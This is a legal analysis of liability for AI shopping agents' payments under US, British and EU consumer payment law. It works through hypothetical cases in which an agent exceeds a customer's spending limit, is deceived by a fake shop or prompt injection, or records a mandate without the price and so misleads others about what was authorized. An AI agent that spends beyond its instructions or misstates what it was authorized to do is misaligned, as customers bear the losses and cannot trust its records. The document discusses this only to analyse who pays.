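An agent provider that supplies its own wallet could also take on duties under Regulation E. The CFPB explains that a company counts as a "financial institution" if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfer services, even if it doesn't hold the consumer's account. The CFPB's example is a mobile wallet for making debit card payments. An agent provider that meets this definition would have to investigate the consumer's complaint itself. A provider whose tokens come from the card network might avoid this duty by arguing that it did not issue an access device.

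### Settled or unclear?

Lawyers disagree about how much of this is still open. Goodwin considers disputes between customers and their banks "largely settled". It says a customer who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows unless she told the bank she had revoked access, or the bank breached its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association asks whether a customer who lets an AI agent into her account has "provided" an access device, and what happens if the agent exceeds its instructions or an attacker compromises it.

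Even the banks' own trade group, whose members would benefit from Goodwin's reading, doesn't treat the question as settled. Lande also leaves it open and warns that banks may end up covering losses from AI agents' mistakes. He asks whether a customer could claim that she was fraudulently induced to share her card because she believed the agent would never buy 260 of anything. That claim might succeed against a provider that advertised a spending limit it knew was broken, but an honest provider whose software makes a mistake hasn't committed fraud.

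Goodwin is probably right about the outcome when an agent that holds the customer's card or password simply overspends, because the customer bears the loss under most readings of "person". But Goodwin cites no court decision about an AI agent, and its rule is less convincing when the agent holds only a limited token or is under an attacker's influence. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys expect AI agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to litigation.

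Two consumer groups, the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America, took part in the symposium behind the Consumer Bankers Association's paper. The discussion was off the record, so the paper doesn't attribute any particular view to them. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, reports that a New York enforcement attorney publicly proposed that AI providers bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. This would put the cost on the company best placed to fix the software. But Regulation E mainly divides losses between the customer and her financial institution, so it wouldn't produce that result unless the provider counted as a financial institution.

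### How much the customer can lose

A customer's share of the loss from an unauthorized transfer depends mostly on how quickly she reports it. The limits are in *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The bank can't charge her anything unless it has already told her about her potential liability, whom to notify, and which days count as business days. If the transfer involved an access device, she must also have accepted the device, for example by requesting and receiving it, and the bank must have provided a way to identify her as its user, such as a PIN.

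Suppose a thief takes a customer's debit card on a Monday and she notices the same day. The thief's software spends $300 on Tuesday and $1,900 on Thursday. Both purchases appear on her next statement, but she doesn't read it, and the thief spends another $700 on the 70th day after the bank sends it.

| When she tells the bank | Stolen by then | The most she can owe |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday of the first week | $300 | $50 |
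| Friday of the first week | $2,200 | $500 |
| 71 days after the statement | $2,900 | $1,200 |

If she reports the theft on Wednesday, she meets the deadline of two business days after learning of it, so her liability can't exceed $50. If she waits until Friday, the limit rises to $500, made up of $50 from Tuesday's purchase and $450 from Thursday's. If the thief had instead spent $1,900 on Tuesday and $300 on Thursday, she would owe at most $350 when reporting on Friday, because only Thursday's purchase happened after the deadline.

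A separate deadline falls 60 days after the bank sends the first statement that shows an unauthorized transfer. Her liability is unlimited for transfers made after that date and before she tells the bank. In the example, she owes the full $700 as well as the earlier $500. The bank must still prove that a timely report would have prevented the transfers made after each deadline. It must also extend the deadlines if she had a good reason for the delay, such as a hospital stay.

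The $50 and $500 limits don't apply to unauthorized transfers made without an access device. The customer then owes nothing for transfers up to the sixtieth day after the statement (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia). If a thief had taken the same sums without an access device, the customer would owe nothing for the first $2,200. She would still owe the $700 from the seventieth day if the bank proved that an earlier report would have stopped it.

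It is unclear which of these rules applies to a copied credential. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* describes the more generous rule as covering transfers "made without an access device". The table of liability limits that Benton reproduces from federal examiners' procedures describes it as covering transfers "not involving loss or theft" of one. If a criminal copies a debit card number from an agent provider's server, the transfer involves an access device, but the customer still has her card and may not think of it as stolen. The difference can cost her up to $500. In practice she may owe nothing under either rule, because, according to Benton, the card networks typically provide for zero liability on unauthorized debit card payments, with some exclusions.

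### Proof and investigation

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability*, the bank has the burden of proof in a lawsuit over the customer's liability. It must show that the transfer was authorized or, if it wasn't, that the conditions for holding the customer liable have been met.

This rule could decide many disputes over AI agents. Suppose a customer denies that an agent that spent $1,900 was hers. A valid login doesn't prove much, because a thief with her password could log in the same way. The bank would need evidence that she gave access to this particular agent, and the provider may be the only one that has it. This burden helps honest victims in case D, but it also helps a customer in case A who wants to keep her $480 laptop without paying for it. The regulation excludes transfers made with fraudulent intent by the consumer, but a bank that can't see her conversation with the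 agent will struggle to prove that intent.

Most customers will complain to the bank long before they think of suing. The CFPB says the bank must begin investigating promptly after an oral or written complaint, report the result within three business days of finishing, and correct an error within one business day of finding it. The bank can't wait for the customer to send more information before it begins, or require her to contact the merchant first. Presumably it can't require her to contact the AI agent's provider first either.

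The investigation must also be reasonable. In a 2019 case, the CFPB faulted a financial institution for automatically rejecting complaints from consumers who had previously done business with the same merchant, without considering other relevant information. By the same reasoning, a bank shouldn't reject a complaint merely because the customer has used an AI agent before. The U.S. Code entitles consumers to triple damages for some failures in this process.

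The duty to correct errors also covers an "incorrect" transfer, but a customer whose agent bought a $1,900 laptop against a $500 limit would have difficulty showing that the transfer itself was incorrect. The bank sent the amount the shop had requested to the right shop, and the mistake was in the agent's choice.

### Contracts that shift the loss

A bank might try to settle these questions in its terms of service. Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). But under the U.S. Code's *§1693l. Waiver of rights* (2024), no agreement with a consumer may waive her rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. An agreement may give her more protection than the act does, and she may give up a claim to settle a dispute.

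The effect of a term like Wells Fargo's therefore depends on the type of loss. If a customer gives an AI agent her password and it overspends, the term may just restate the result under the access-device exclusion. If a criminal's software uses her stolen password, a term that made her pay for the loss would be invalid. The bank also can't define "furnished" to cover a customer who was tricked. The CFPB accepts that a customer can give an agent actual authority, and the bank may be able to use the contract as evidence that she did. But the authority would have to be real, and a clause that treats every payment by any software as authorized would look a lot like a waiver.

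PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) says that regulators are reportedly examining banks' liability policies for AI agents, including whether those policies are unfair.

### Business payments and wires

When a company's AI agent pays a supplier from the company's account, or a consumer's agent sends a wire, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies instead of Regulation E. Goodwin says every state has adopted this model law in substantially identical form. Article 4A covers payment orders, which are instructions telling a bank to send money. The *Agentic Payments Playbook*, a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that it also covers some instant payments. The card agreement and the network's rules mainly govern purchases with a company debit card, which generally fall outside both Regulation E and Article 4A.

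A customer must pay for an order that it authorized or that binds it under the law of agency. A company can therefore be liable for an order made with only apparent authority, which doesn't count as authority in Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer. A company can also be bound by an order that nobody authorized if the bank checked the order using an agreed security procedure.

A security procedure is a method the bank and the customer have agreed on for verifying that orders come from the customer, such as a secret code, a phone call or a cryptographic key. The Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E* says that Article 4A encourages banks to use security procedures to verify orders, including consumers' telephone orders to send money over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire system. If an order passes the procedure, the customer generally has to pay for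 it even if a thief sent it.

That result holds only if the judge finds that the procedure was commercially reasonable. Under section 4A-202, the judge considers the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. A procedure that suits a bakery paying its flour bill may be too weak for a company that sends $10 million a day. But a customer loses this protection if it refuses a reasonable procedure the bank offers and agrees in writing to be bound by orders that pass a weaker one it chose instead. A company might do this, for example, because the bank's procedure requires two employees to approve every payment and the company wants its AI agent to pay bills alone.

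The bank must also prove that it followed the procedure and accepted the order in good faith, meaning honestly and in line with reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. A bank that knows a thief has the company's key can't accept another order just because the key is valid.

Article 4A lets a company control an AI agent by giving its bank written instructions that restrict which orders the bank may accept. Regulation E doesn't clearly offer this control. The bank must follow the instructions if they don't conflict with its agreement with the company and it has had a reasonable chance to act on them. For example, a company can tell its bank in writing to reject any order from the agent above $500. If the bank then accepts an order for $1,900 that the company never authorized, the bank can't rely on the security procedure to make the company pay.

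Even if the bank did everything correctly, the company can escape liability for an unauthorized order under section 4A-203 if it proves that the culprit wasn't someone it had entrusted with payments, hadn't gained access to its payment systems, and hadn't obtained the information needed for the breach from a source it controlled. Whether the company was careful doesn't matter. This is hard to prove in an ordinary theft, and AI agents make it harder. If a criminal steals the key from an agent provider's server, the company could argue that it doesn't control that server, while the bank could argue that the company chose the provider and entrusted it with payments.

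The two regimes can therefore give very different results for the same crime. If a criminal steals a credential and uses it to take $1,900, a consumer who reports the theft promptly loses at most $50, while a company may lose the full amount. A contract can't take away the consumer's protection, but a bank can agree in writing to bear more of a company's losses than Article 4A requires.

### The four cases under both regimes

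The consumer column assumes that the AI agent, or the criminal's software in case D, paid with a debit card. The Article 4A column assumes that the agent or software ordered the bank to send the money, and that the order passed a commercially reasonable security procedure, which the bank followed in good faith.

| Case | Consumer's account under Regulation E | Business payment or wire under Article 4A |
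|---|---|---|
| A: a $480 laptop, as asked | The customer bears the cost. **Settled.** | The customer bears the cost. **Settled.** |
| B: a $1,900 laptop | The customer probably bears the cost if she gave the provider her card or password, or if she keeps the laptop. **Unsettled** if the agent used a limited token. | The customer bears the cost unless the bank ignored a written limit on an order the customer hadn't authorized. **Fairly settled**, though the rule predates AI agents. |
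| C: $480 to a fake shop | The customer bears the cost if the payment counts as her own purchase, and the bank bears most of it if it counts as a fraudster's use of her account. **Unsettled.** | The customer probably bears the cost, because the order came from its own agent and passed the procedure. **Unsettled** if an attacker took control of the agent. |
| D: a criminal's software | The bank bears all but $50 if the customer reports promptly. **Settled**, except for how the limits apply to a copied credential. | The customer bears the cost unless it proves that the breach came from outside its own people, systems and sources. **Unsettled** if the criminal stole the credential from an agent provider. |

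## United States: liability for card payments

If the customer in case B had given her AI agent a credit card, the $1,900 would have appeared as a charge on her next statement instead of leaving her checking account, and she could have disputed it before paying. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 and Regulation Z, which implements it, would govern the dispute. They protect her better than Regulation E does if a thief uses the card, but they make it harder to argue that an agent she chose had no authority. Unlike Regulation E, they also let her dispute a purchase because of a problem with the goods. PYMNTS reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing what an AI agent bought.

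These laws determine what the customer owes the issuer. The card networks' rules then determine whether the issuer or the merchant bears the loss.

### The $50 limit

The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* contains the rule, section 1026.12(b), and official comments on it. A cardholder owes at most $50 for "unauthorized use" of her card, or the amount obtained through that use before she notified the issuer, if that is less. A use is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and she received no benefit from it. Implied authority covers what the cardholder didn't spell out but evidently wanted, such as an assistant's choice of FedEx to send a package.

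The limit doesn't rise if the customer reports the theft late. In the earlier example, a thief stole $2,900 over ten weeks, and a debit card customer who was slow to report it could owe $1,200. With a credit card, she would ordinarily owe no more than $50. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* describes this protection as much broader than Regulation E's, though not as praise, since the group's members issue cards.

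The 60-day deadline for reporting billing errors is part of a separate procedure. According to the CFPB's comment, it doesn't affect the $50 limit on liability for unauthorized use. Bankers sometimes assume that cardholders must also report unauthorized use within 60 days of the statement, and an answer in BankersOnline's *Credit Card Use Claims* repeats this mistake.

A cardholder usually owes nothing for an online theft. The issuer can charge her the $50 only if she has accepted the card and the issuer has told her about her liability, told her how to report a theft, and provided a way to identify the card's user. According to the official comment, a card number doesn't identify the user, even with the expiry date and security code. So if a criminal's software enters a stolen number, as in case D, she owes nothing. The issuer might be able to claim the $50 if the criminal got past a fingerprint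 check.

If the issuer sues her for the money, it must also prove that the use was authorized or that it met the conditions for charging her $50, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *§1643 Liability of Holder of Credit Card*. It must investigate before holding her liable. The official comment suggests comparing the purchase with her usual ones, checking where the merchant delivered the goods, and asking what she knows about the person who used the card. The delivery address should help in many disputes over AI agents. If a criminal's software ordered the laptop, the laptop probably went to an address she has never used, whereas her own agent would have sent it to her home.

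Companies get the $50 limit too, with one exception. If an issuer provides ten or more cards for a company's employees, the two can agree that the company will bear more of the loss. The exception refers to employees, and under the comment, an issuer can't rely on it for a business with only three employees. A firm with three employees and twenty AI agents, each with its own card, therefore has a good argument that it keeps the limit.

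### Apparent authority and borrowed cards

Regulation E considers only actual authority, so a customer's private $500 limit on her agent helps her under that rule, though she may still lose because she handed over the card. Regulation Z also counts apparent authority, which depends on what she led others to believe. A shop that couldn't know about the limit may reasonably have believed that the agent could spend $1,900, in which case the use would be authorized. Goodwin says this broad standard "arguably covers" an agent that exceeds its actual authority.

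Courts have applied the standard to people for decades. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), an Alabama case, a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The cardholder said he had also written to ask American Express not to let charges on the account exceed $1,000. The court still held him liable for the full amount because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card. The court feared that a dishonest cardholder could otherwise let friends run up charges and then pay only $50.

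In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York held that a pilot had apparent authority to make fuel card charges that the cardholder, Towers, hadn't allowed. Towers had leased a jet and let the pilot use the card for flights that carried its own executives, but he also charged about $89,000 for charter flights. The court noted that pilots customarily carried such cards, that this one bore the jet's registration number, and that he had used it to fuel the same plane before. Only the passengers were different, and the fuel sellers had no reason to ask about them.

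An issuer could make the same argument in case B. The shop saw a valid card, the customer's name and her home address, and charged its normal price for a laptop. The $500 limit was in a conversation the shop never saw. The customer could answer that the fuel sellers in *Towers* knew they were dealing with a pilot, while the shop thought it was dealing with her. That answer may not help her much, because a court that finds no separate agent might treat the purchase as her own.

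She has a better argument if the agent sent her $500 limit to the shop with the order, since that would rule out apparent authority. If she also returns the laptop, and so receives no benefit, the purchase looks unauthorized and her liability falls to $50 or less.

The issuer would then cite an official comment on people who exceed their authority. Under that comment, a cardholder who gives someone her card and permission to use it is liable for that person's charges, unless she has told the issuer that the person may no longer use it. The comment makes no exception for a merchant who knew about the limit. But it appears under the heading "Implied or apparent authority", and under another comment, state law determines whether authority exists. A court could therefore read the first comment as describing the usual case, in which the merchant doesn't know about the limit. No court seems to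 have decided this for an AI agent, but the customer's reading fits the definition better.

Apparent authority can also arise when a cardholder doesn't read their statements. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an assistant fraudulently obtained a card on her employer's account and used it for months. The same appeals court held that the employer hadn't given her apparent authority to get the card, but that his failure to examine the statements created apparent authority for charges made after he'd had a reasonable time to spot the fraud. This weakens the rule that cardholders owe nothing extra for reporting late. It could matter for an AI agent that makes many small purchases, because a customer who delegates their shopping may stop checking what the agent buys.

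Fraud cancels the agent's authority, and Regulation Z favors the customer more than Regulation E does in cases of fraud. Under the CFPB's comments on Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone got the access device by fraud. The matching Regulation Z comment, which applies to credit cards, also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. In case C, or after a prompt injection, the customer can argue that the fake shop started the payment by deceiving her agent, even though it never stole her card. The issuer can reply that her own agent started the payment.

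The comment more clearly protects a customer who gives her card details to a fraudulent agent provider. James Simcox of the payments company Equals expects criminals to run agent platforms that people sign up for and authorize, according to Payment Expert's *Agentic commerce is built. The rulebook isn’t*. Such a platform obtains the customer's card details by fraud, so the charges should be unauthorized even though she entered the details herself.

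### Disputing the goods instead

A customer can avoid arguing over whether the agent had authority by disputing the purchase itself. Under Regulation Z, a charge is a billing error if she didn't accept the goods or services or the merchant didn't deliver them as agreed. She must send the issuer written notice within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the error. The issuer must then investigate and, if she is right, credit her account.

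In case C, her best option is to dispute the charge as a billing error. Suppose the agent paid $480 to a fake shop and the laptop never arrived. She doesn't have to show who started the payment or what her agent was allowed to do, because non-delivery is a billing error even if she approved every detail of the order.

Case B is harder because the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. The customer can't easily argue that it failed to deliver "as agreed" unless her $500 limit was part of the order. But if she refuses the parcel or sends it back promptly, she may be able to argue that she never accepted the laptop. State law determines what counts as acceptance, and a customer who uses the laptop for a month has accepted it. Goodwin thinks this gives a consumer more scope to reverse an agent's purchase than the rules on authority do.

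A separate right, in section 1026.12(c), lets her raise against the issuer most of the claims and defenses that she has against the merchant. She can withhold payment for the disputed purchase, and the issuer can't report the amount as delinquent until it has investigated. The right comes with several conditions:

- She must first try in good faith to settle the dispute with the merchant.
- Unless the merchant has certain ties to the issuer, the purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. State law determines where an online purchase takes place.
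- She can't raise tort claims, such as a claim for damages for fraud, though she can still say that the shop broke its contract.
- The right covers only what she still owes on the purchase. If she pays it off, she loses the right, though she can still report a billing error in time.

The last condition could hurt people who use AI agents to manage their bills. If an agent pays the whole card balance each month, the customer would lose the right to withhold the $1,900.

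This right doesn't create new claims. If state law requires the customer to pay the shop for what her agent ordered, she has no defense against the shop and so none against the issuer. In case B, she needs a defense such as mistake or lack of authority, so she again faces the questions that the billing-error route might have avoided.

The rules also assume that the cardholder knows the merchant. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) examines Visa's new framework for agent payments, and Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) summarizes its argument. Visa treats the agent provider as an intermediary, while most consumer protection rules assume that consumers deal directly with merchants. A cardholder whose agent chose the shop may learn its name only from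 her card statement, and she then has to start by asking that shop for a refund.

Some losses fall outside both routes. Robert Kraal, co-founder of the payments company Silverflow, gave Payment Expert the example of a holiday. If a travel agent sells a flight and a hotel as a package and the airline cancels, the whole trip is cancelled. If an AI agent books them separately, the hotel still charges for the room. The customer thinks she bought one holiday, but she has nothing to dispute with the hotel because it delivered what it promised.

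### How a chargeback moves the loss

Once the issuer has credited the customer, it can try to recover the money from the merchant. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that issuers generally pay first and then use the chargeback process to pass the loss to the merchant's bank, which passes it to the merchant. In case B, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The customer tells the issuer that she disputes the $1,900. The issuer credits her account, often provisionally, and chooses the network's category for the dispute, such as fraud or undelivered goods.
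2. The issuer files the chargeback with the network, which moves $1,900 from the merchant's bank to the issuer.
3. The merchant's bank takes the $1,900 from the merchant, usually with a fee.
4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence to its bank, which forwards it to the issuer through the network.
5. The issuer gives up the claim or contests the evidence. If neither side gives way, the network decides.

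American Express often acts as issuer, network and merchant's bank at once, so it can run the whole process itself.

The category matters because different claims require different evidence to rebut. For an ordinary online purchase, the merchant normally bears the loss from fraud. The issuer normally bears it if the customer was authenticated at checkout, for example with a code or fingerprint through 3-D Secure, the card networks' system for such checks. Suresh, who leads work on agent commerce at the merchant payment processor Worldpay, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that similar rules generally apply when an agent authenticates properly and pays with a correctly issued token.

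This shift covers only fraud. Authentication doesn't move the loss to the issuer if the customer says that her agent misunderstood her or that the laptop never arrived. Suresh also writes that "no liability shift exists yet" for agent payments, which seems to mean that the networks haven't written one specifically for agents' mistakes.

The evidence in a dispute should depend on what the customer claims:

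| The customer's claim | Evidence for the customer | Evidence for the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| "That wasn't my agent" | An unfamiliar device or delivery address, and no account with the agent provider | A successful authentication, a token issued for her agent, and delivery to her home |
| "My agent broke my limit" | A dated record of her instruction, and proof that she refused or returned the laptop | A signed mandate that allowed the price, or a record that she approved the final order |
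| "The laptop never came" | Her messages to the shop, and tracking data that shows no delivery | A delivery record with her address |

The merchant may have trouble getting the evidence for the middle row, because the agent provider usually holds the record of what the customer asked for. Without a signed mandate, Suresh says, such a dispute "becomes a coin flip", and issuers tend to side with the cardholder. Goodwin advises providers to make sure they can show what the customer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions, and says a checkbox or voice prompt isn't enough.

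### What Visa and Mastercard require

Witherspoon and colleagues report that Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin, the provider's main duties under the framework are to register with Visa, verify and authenticate the customer's instruction, enforce controls that match what the customer allowed, and keep records of the instruction and the transaction.

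According to Visa's technical documents, the provider needs an identifying number to request payment tokens, though an intermediary can hold the number and request tokens for several providers. The customer sets up a passkey on her own device, and the provider sends her encrypted instruction to Visa. The provider can later update or cancel the instruction, according to Visa's overview for developers. It retrieves payment credentials for the purchase and reports the outcome to Visa.

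If the provider sends an instruction with a $500 limit and later reports a $1,900 purchase, comparing the two records would reveal the overspend. This works only if the instruction includes the limit. If the agent wrote "laptop" and left out the price, the record would support the merchant's case and mislead everyone else about what the customer had authorized.

Goodwin says a provider that follows Visa's rules will probably avoid network fines, but its customers can still sue it for breaking its contract or exceeding the authority they gave. The duties Visa imposes therefore help to prove who was at fault, but they don't make the provider pay the customer or the merchant.

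Mastercard has a similar program, Agent Pay. Its tokens link a particular AI agent to a customer's account and mandates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Suresh describes an acceptance framework that lets merchants take these payments under their existing card agreements. AlgeriaTech reports that in March 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, which records what the customer authorized so that later changes can be detected. Suresh thinks such records could support a future rule on who pays, but says neither network has yet settled who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake.

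PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Visa is developing dispute, chargeback and fraud rules for agents, partly because banks fear many calls from customers who say their agents misunderstood them. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has set up a task force on agents, but it doesn't decide who is liable.

An issuer can also refuse to take the risk. JPMorgan Chase now blocks AI agents from shopping with its credit cards if customers have given the agents their card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

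### Zero liability and American Express's promise

The card networks promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorized transactions, subject to conditions. This adds little for credit cards, since the law already limits the cardholder's loss to $50, and often to nothing for online purchases. Debit card customers gain more, because they could otherwise owe $500 or more. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that many issuers offer more protection than the law requires.

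But zero liability applies only to *unauthorized* transactions. It probably doesn't help the customer if the agent had apparent authority to spend $1,900, or if she furnished her debit card to the provider. It therefore protects her well in case D but hardly at all in case B.

On 14 April 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which would cover charges caused by an AI agent's error. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* lists the conditions. The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express. The agent must be registered and use the company's software kit for agent payments. It must also send American Express the customer's "authenticated purchase intent", a record of what the customer wants, which the customer has confirmed. An error is a purchase that differs from this record.

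If the record reads "a laptop for at most $500" and the agent spends $1,900, the promise should cover her. She must first start a return with the merchant, if possible. Eligible charges include the full price and other reasonable charges she incurred because of the error.

American Express may, however, reject a claim if the customer's intent was subjective or impossible to verify, as with the words "best" and "really nice". A customer who asked for the best laptop under $500 could claim if the agent spent more than that, but not because she disliked the laptop it chose. The traveler with one hour to clear customs probably couldn't claim either, because the flight met every condition she had written down. The promise also doesn't clearly cover case C, in which the agent paid $480 for a laptop as the customer had asked, although she could still use the ordinary dispute process.

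American Express described all this as a future benefit, said full terms would follow, and reserved the right to change them. Fortune (2026) quotes its head of innovation, Luke Gebb, as saying there had probably been "as many press releases" about agent commerce as transactions. With so few purchases by agents, the promise would have cost the company little at first.

Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) reports that in October the company presented a framework for checking the customer's intent before the agent pays. ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use its software kit. Purchases through the wallet carry the card's usual protections, according to Apetrei's *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (2026). But the customer's approval of each purchase could work against her in a dispute. If she approves a $1,900 order without reading it, American Express could say that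 the purchase matches her authenticated intent, even if it differs from what she told the agent earlier.

### The merchants' objection

In case B, the shop advertised a laptop for $1,900 and shipped it as ordered. The mistake happened between the customer and her agent. Yet if the issuer accepts that she never took the laptop, the shop loses the sale and pays the chargeback fee, and it may get back a laptop it can no longer sell as new. A hotel or airline can lose more, because a customer cannot return a room or seat after the night or flight has passed.

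Merchants also worry about customers who lie. Suresh expects some to say that their agent "went rogue" when it did what they asked. Goodwin describes a milder version, in which a customer who regrets the agent's choice claims not to have accepted the goods. Merchants with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose their payment processing. Goodwin adds that large merchants can use contracts to make agent providers cover these losses, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

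The card networks argue that better records will reduce disputes. American Express expects merchants to see fewer disputes and chargebacks because it can follow each transaction from end to end. Visa says its European program links each payment directly to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction.

This works well against dishonest claims. If the record shows that the customer allowed $2,000, she can't easily claim she set a $500 limit. But in an honest case B, the same record proves that the agent broke its instructions, so it helps the customer but not the merchant. American Express promises to protect the cardholder but, as Suresh points out, doesn't specify which losses the merchant must absorb.

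Simcox and Kraal think the customer should pay if the agent stays within its instructions but chooses badly. That would spare merchants many disputes over taste, but it wouldn't resolve case B, in which the agent breaks a clear limit. Making the provider pay would spare the shop, but current network rules mostly require the provider to keep records. Until the rules require more, a small shop's best protection may be to ask for the customer's limit before it ships the laptop.

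### The four cases with a credit card

The table assumes an online purchase by a consumer in the United States, and it leaves out American Express's promise.

| Case | What the customer probably owes | Who probably bears any other loss | How settled is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a $480 laptop, as asked | $480 | Nobody, unless she disputes the charge dishonestly and the merchant can't prove its case | Settled in law, but hard to prove without records |
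| B: a $1,900 laptop | $1,900 if she keeps it, and perhaps nothing if she promptly refuses or returns it | The merchant, if the issuer accepts that she never took the goods | Unsettled, especially if the shop received her limit |
| C: $480 to a fake shop | Nothing if no laptop arrives and she reports it in time | The fake shop, or its bank if the shop has disappeared | Fairly settled for undelivered goods |
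| D: a criminal's software | Nothing if the criminal used only the card details, and otherwise at most $50 | The merchant, or the issuer if the purchase passed authentication | Settled, unless she ignored earlier statements |

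## Britain and the European Union: consent, authentication and refunds

In Britain and the European Union, a customer's right to a refund depends first on whether she consented to the payment. Both systems follow the second Payment Services Directive, an EU law of 2015. Britain wrote it into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept them after leaving the EU. The rules cover transfers and card payments, though the Consumer Credit Act governs British credit cards on some points. In the British examples below, the laptop customer's limit is £500, and the agent uses her bank account or debit card unless the text mentions a credit card.

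### Consent, proof and refunds

A payment counts as authorized only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. She must consent in the form she agreed with her bank, such as entering a passcode in its app. If she denies consenting, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. Even then, a record that someone used her card or login isn't necessarily enough to show that she authorized the payment.

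The bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. The customer normally has 13 months to report the payment. The bank can make her cover up to £35 of the loss (€50 in the EU) if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or credential. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she failed in her duty to protect her credentials, either deliberately or through gross negligence.

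In case D, where a criminal's software pays with stolen credentials, an honest and reasonably careful customer therefore loses at most £35. The customer in case B, the £1,900 laptop, has a harder claim. The regulations have no equivalent of the American exclusion for a customer who gave her card to someone else, and she doesn't have to show that she got no benefit from the purchase. But she still has to explain why she didn't consent to a purchase her own agent made.

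### What a £100 budget authorizes

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent that it may spend £100 a month on household supplies. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, an analysis by the British law firm Pinsent Masons, uses a similar budget to argue that the customer hasn't specifically authorized any single transaction, so it is unclear what would count as an unauthorized one. But the regulations don't require her to approve each payment separately. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, notes that a payer can consent in advance. Since she can also consent to a series of payments, a court could reasonably treat the budget as consent to every purchase within it.

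It is less clear what happens when a purchase exceeds the limit. If the agent spends £30 on detergent, £45 on water filters and £40 on batteries, the third purchase takes the total to £115. The refund rule applies to whole payments, so if the third one fell outside her consent, the bank would owe her £40, not just the £15 excess. Lawyers and industry participants discussed a smaller overspend in June 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). In their example, the customer sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202. On a strict reading, the bank would have to refund the full £202.

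The bank would reply that it never saw the limit. It had agreed with the customer that a passcode or card details would signal her consent, and her agent entered them. Entering them can't be enough by itself to show consent, but the customer also chose the agent and gave it access. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides complaints against British financial firms, has in some cases applied the law of agency to people who let someone else use their card, holding the cardholder responsible even when the other person spent more than agreed. If the same reasoning applied to software, the customer in case B would bear the £1,900.

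Whether it applies is unsettled. The roundtable notes record the view that the law has no recognized framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent unless the agent's acts count as those of a legal person. Some participants thought this overstated how new the problem is, since existing law has already been applied to automated trading.

Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators could divide authorization into two stages. The first would establish whether the customer authorized the agent and what she authorized it to do. The second would check whether each payment stayed within those limits, and the company that deployed the agent might take some responsibility for that. This would help the customer in case B if someone kept a reliable record of the £500 limit. Participants at the roundtable considered liability relatively clear when a retail customer sets her agent's limits in advance,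 but they worried that agents will increasingly take instructions in open-ended conversation, which makes it much less clear what the customer has agreed to.

### Subscriptions and payment-initiation services

The law already allows merchants to take payments while the customer is absent. For example, a customer who joins a gym agrees to monthly card charges, and her bank checks her identity at sign-up. The gym starts each later payment itself. A customer who gives an AI agent a budget also consents once to many payments, but without specifying the shops.

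The directive also protects a customer who consents without knowing the price. She can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the payment went through the merchant, her authorization didn't specify the exact amount, and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected given her previous spending and the circumstances. This rule could help in case B even if she consented, because someone who set a £500 limit would hardly expect to pay £1,900. The bank would say that the rule doesn't apply because the agent authorized exactly £1,900 at the checkout. The answer depends on whether her consent was the instruction she gave on Monday or the order the agent placed on Thursday.

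A payment-initiation service is a closer model for the agent provider. It is a regulated company that sends a payment order to the customer's bank for her, usually when she chooses "pay by bank" at an online checkout. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that such services need her explicit consent. They may not change the amount or the payee. The bank refunds the customer for an unauthorized payment and can recover the money from the service if the service was responsible.

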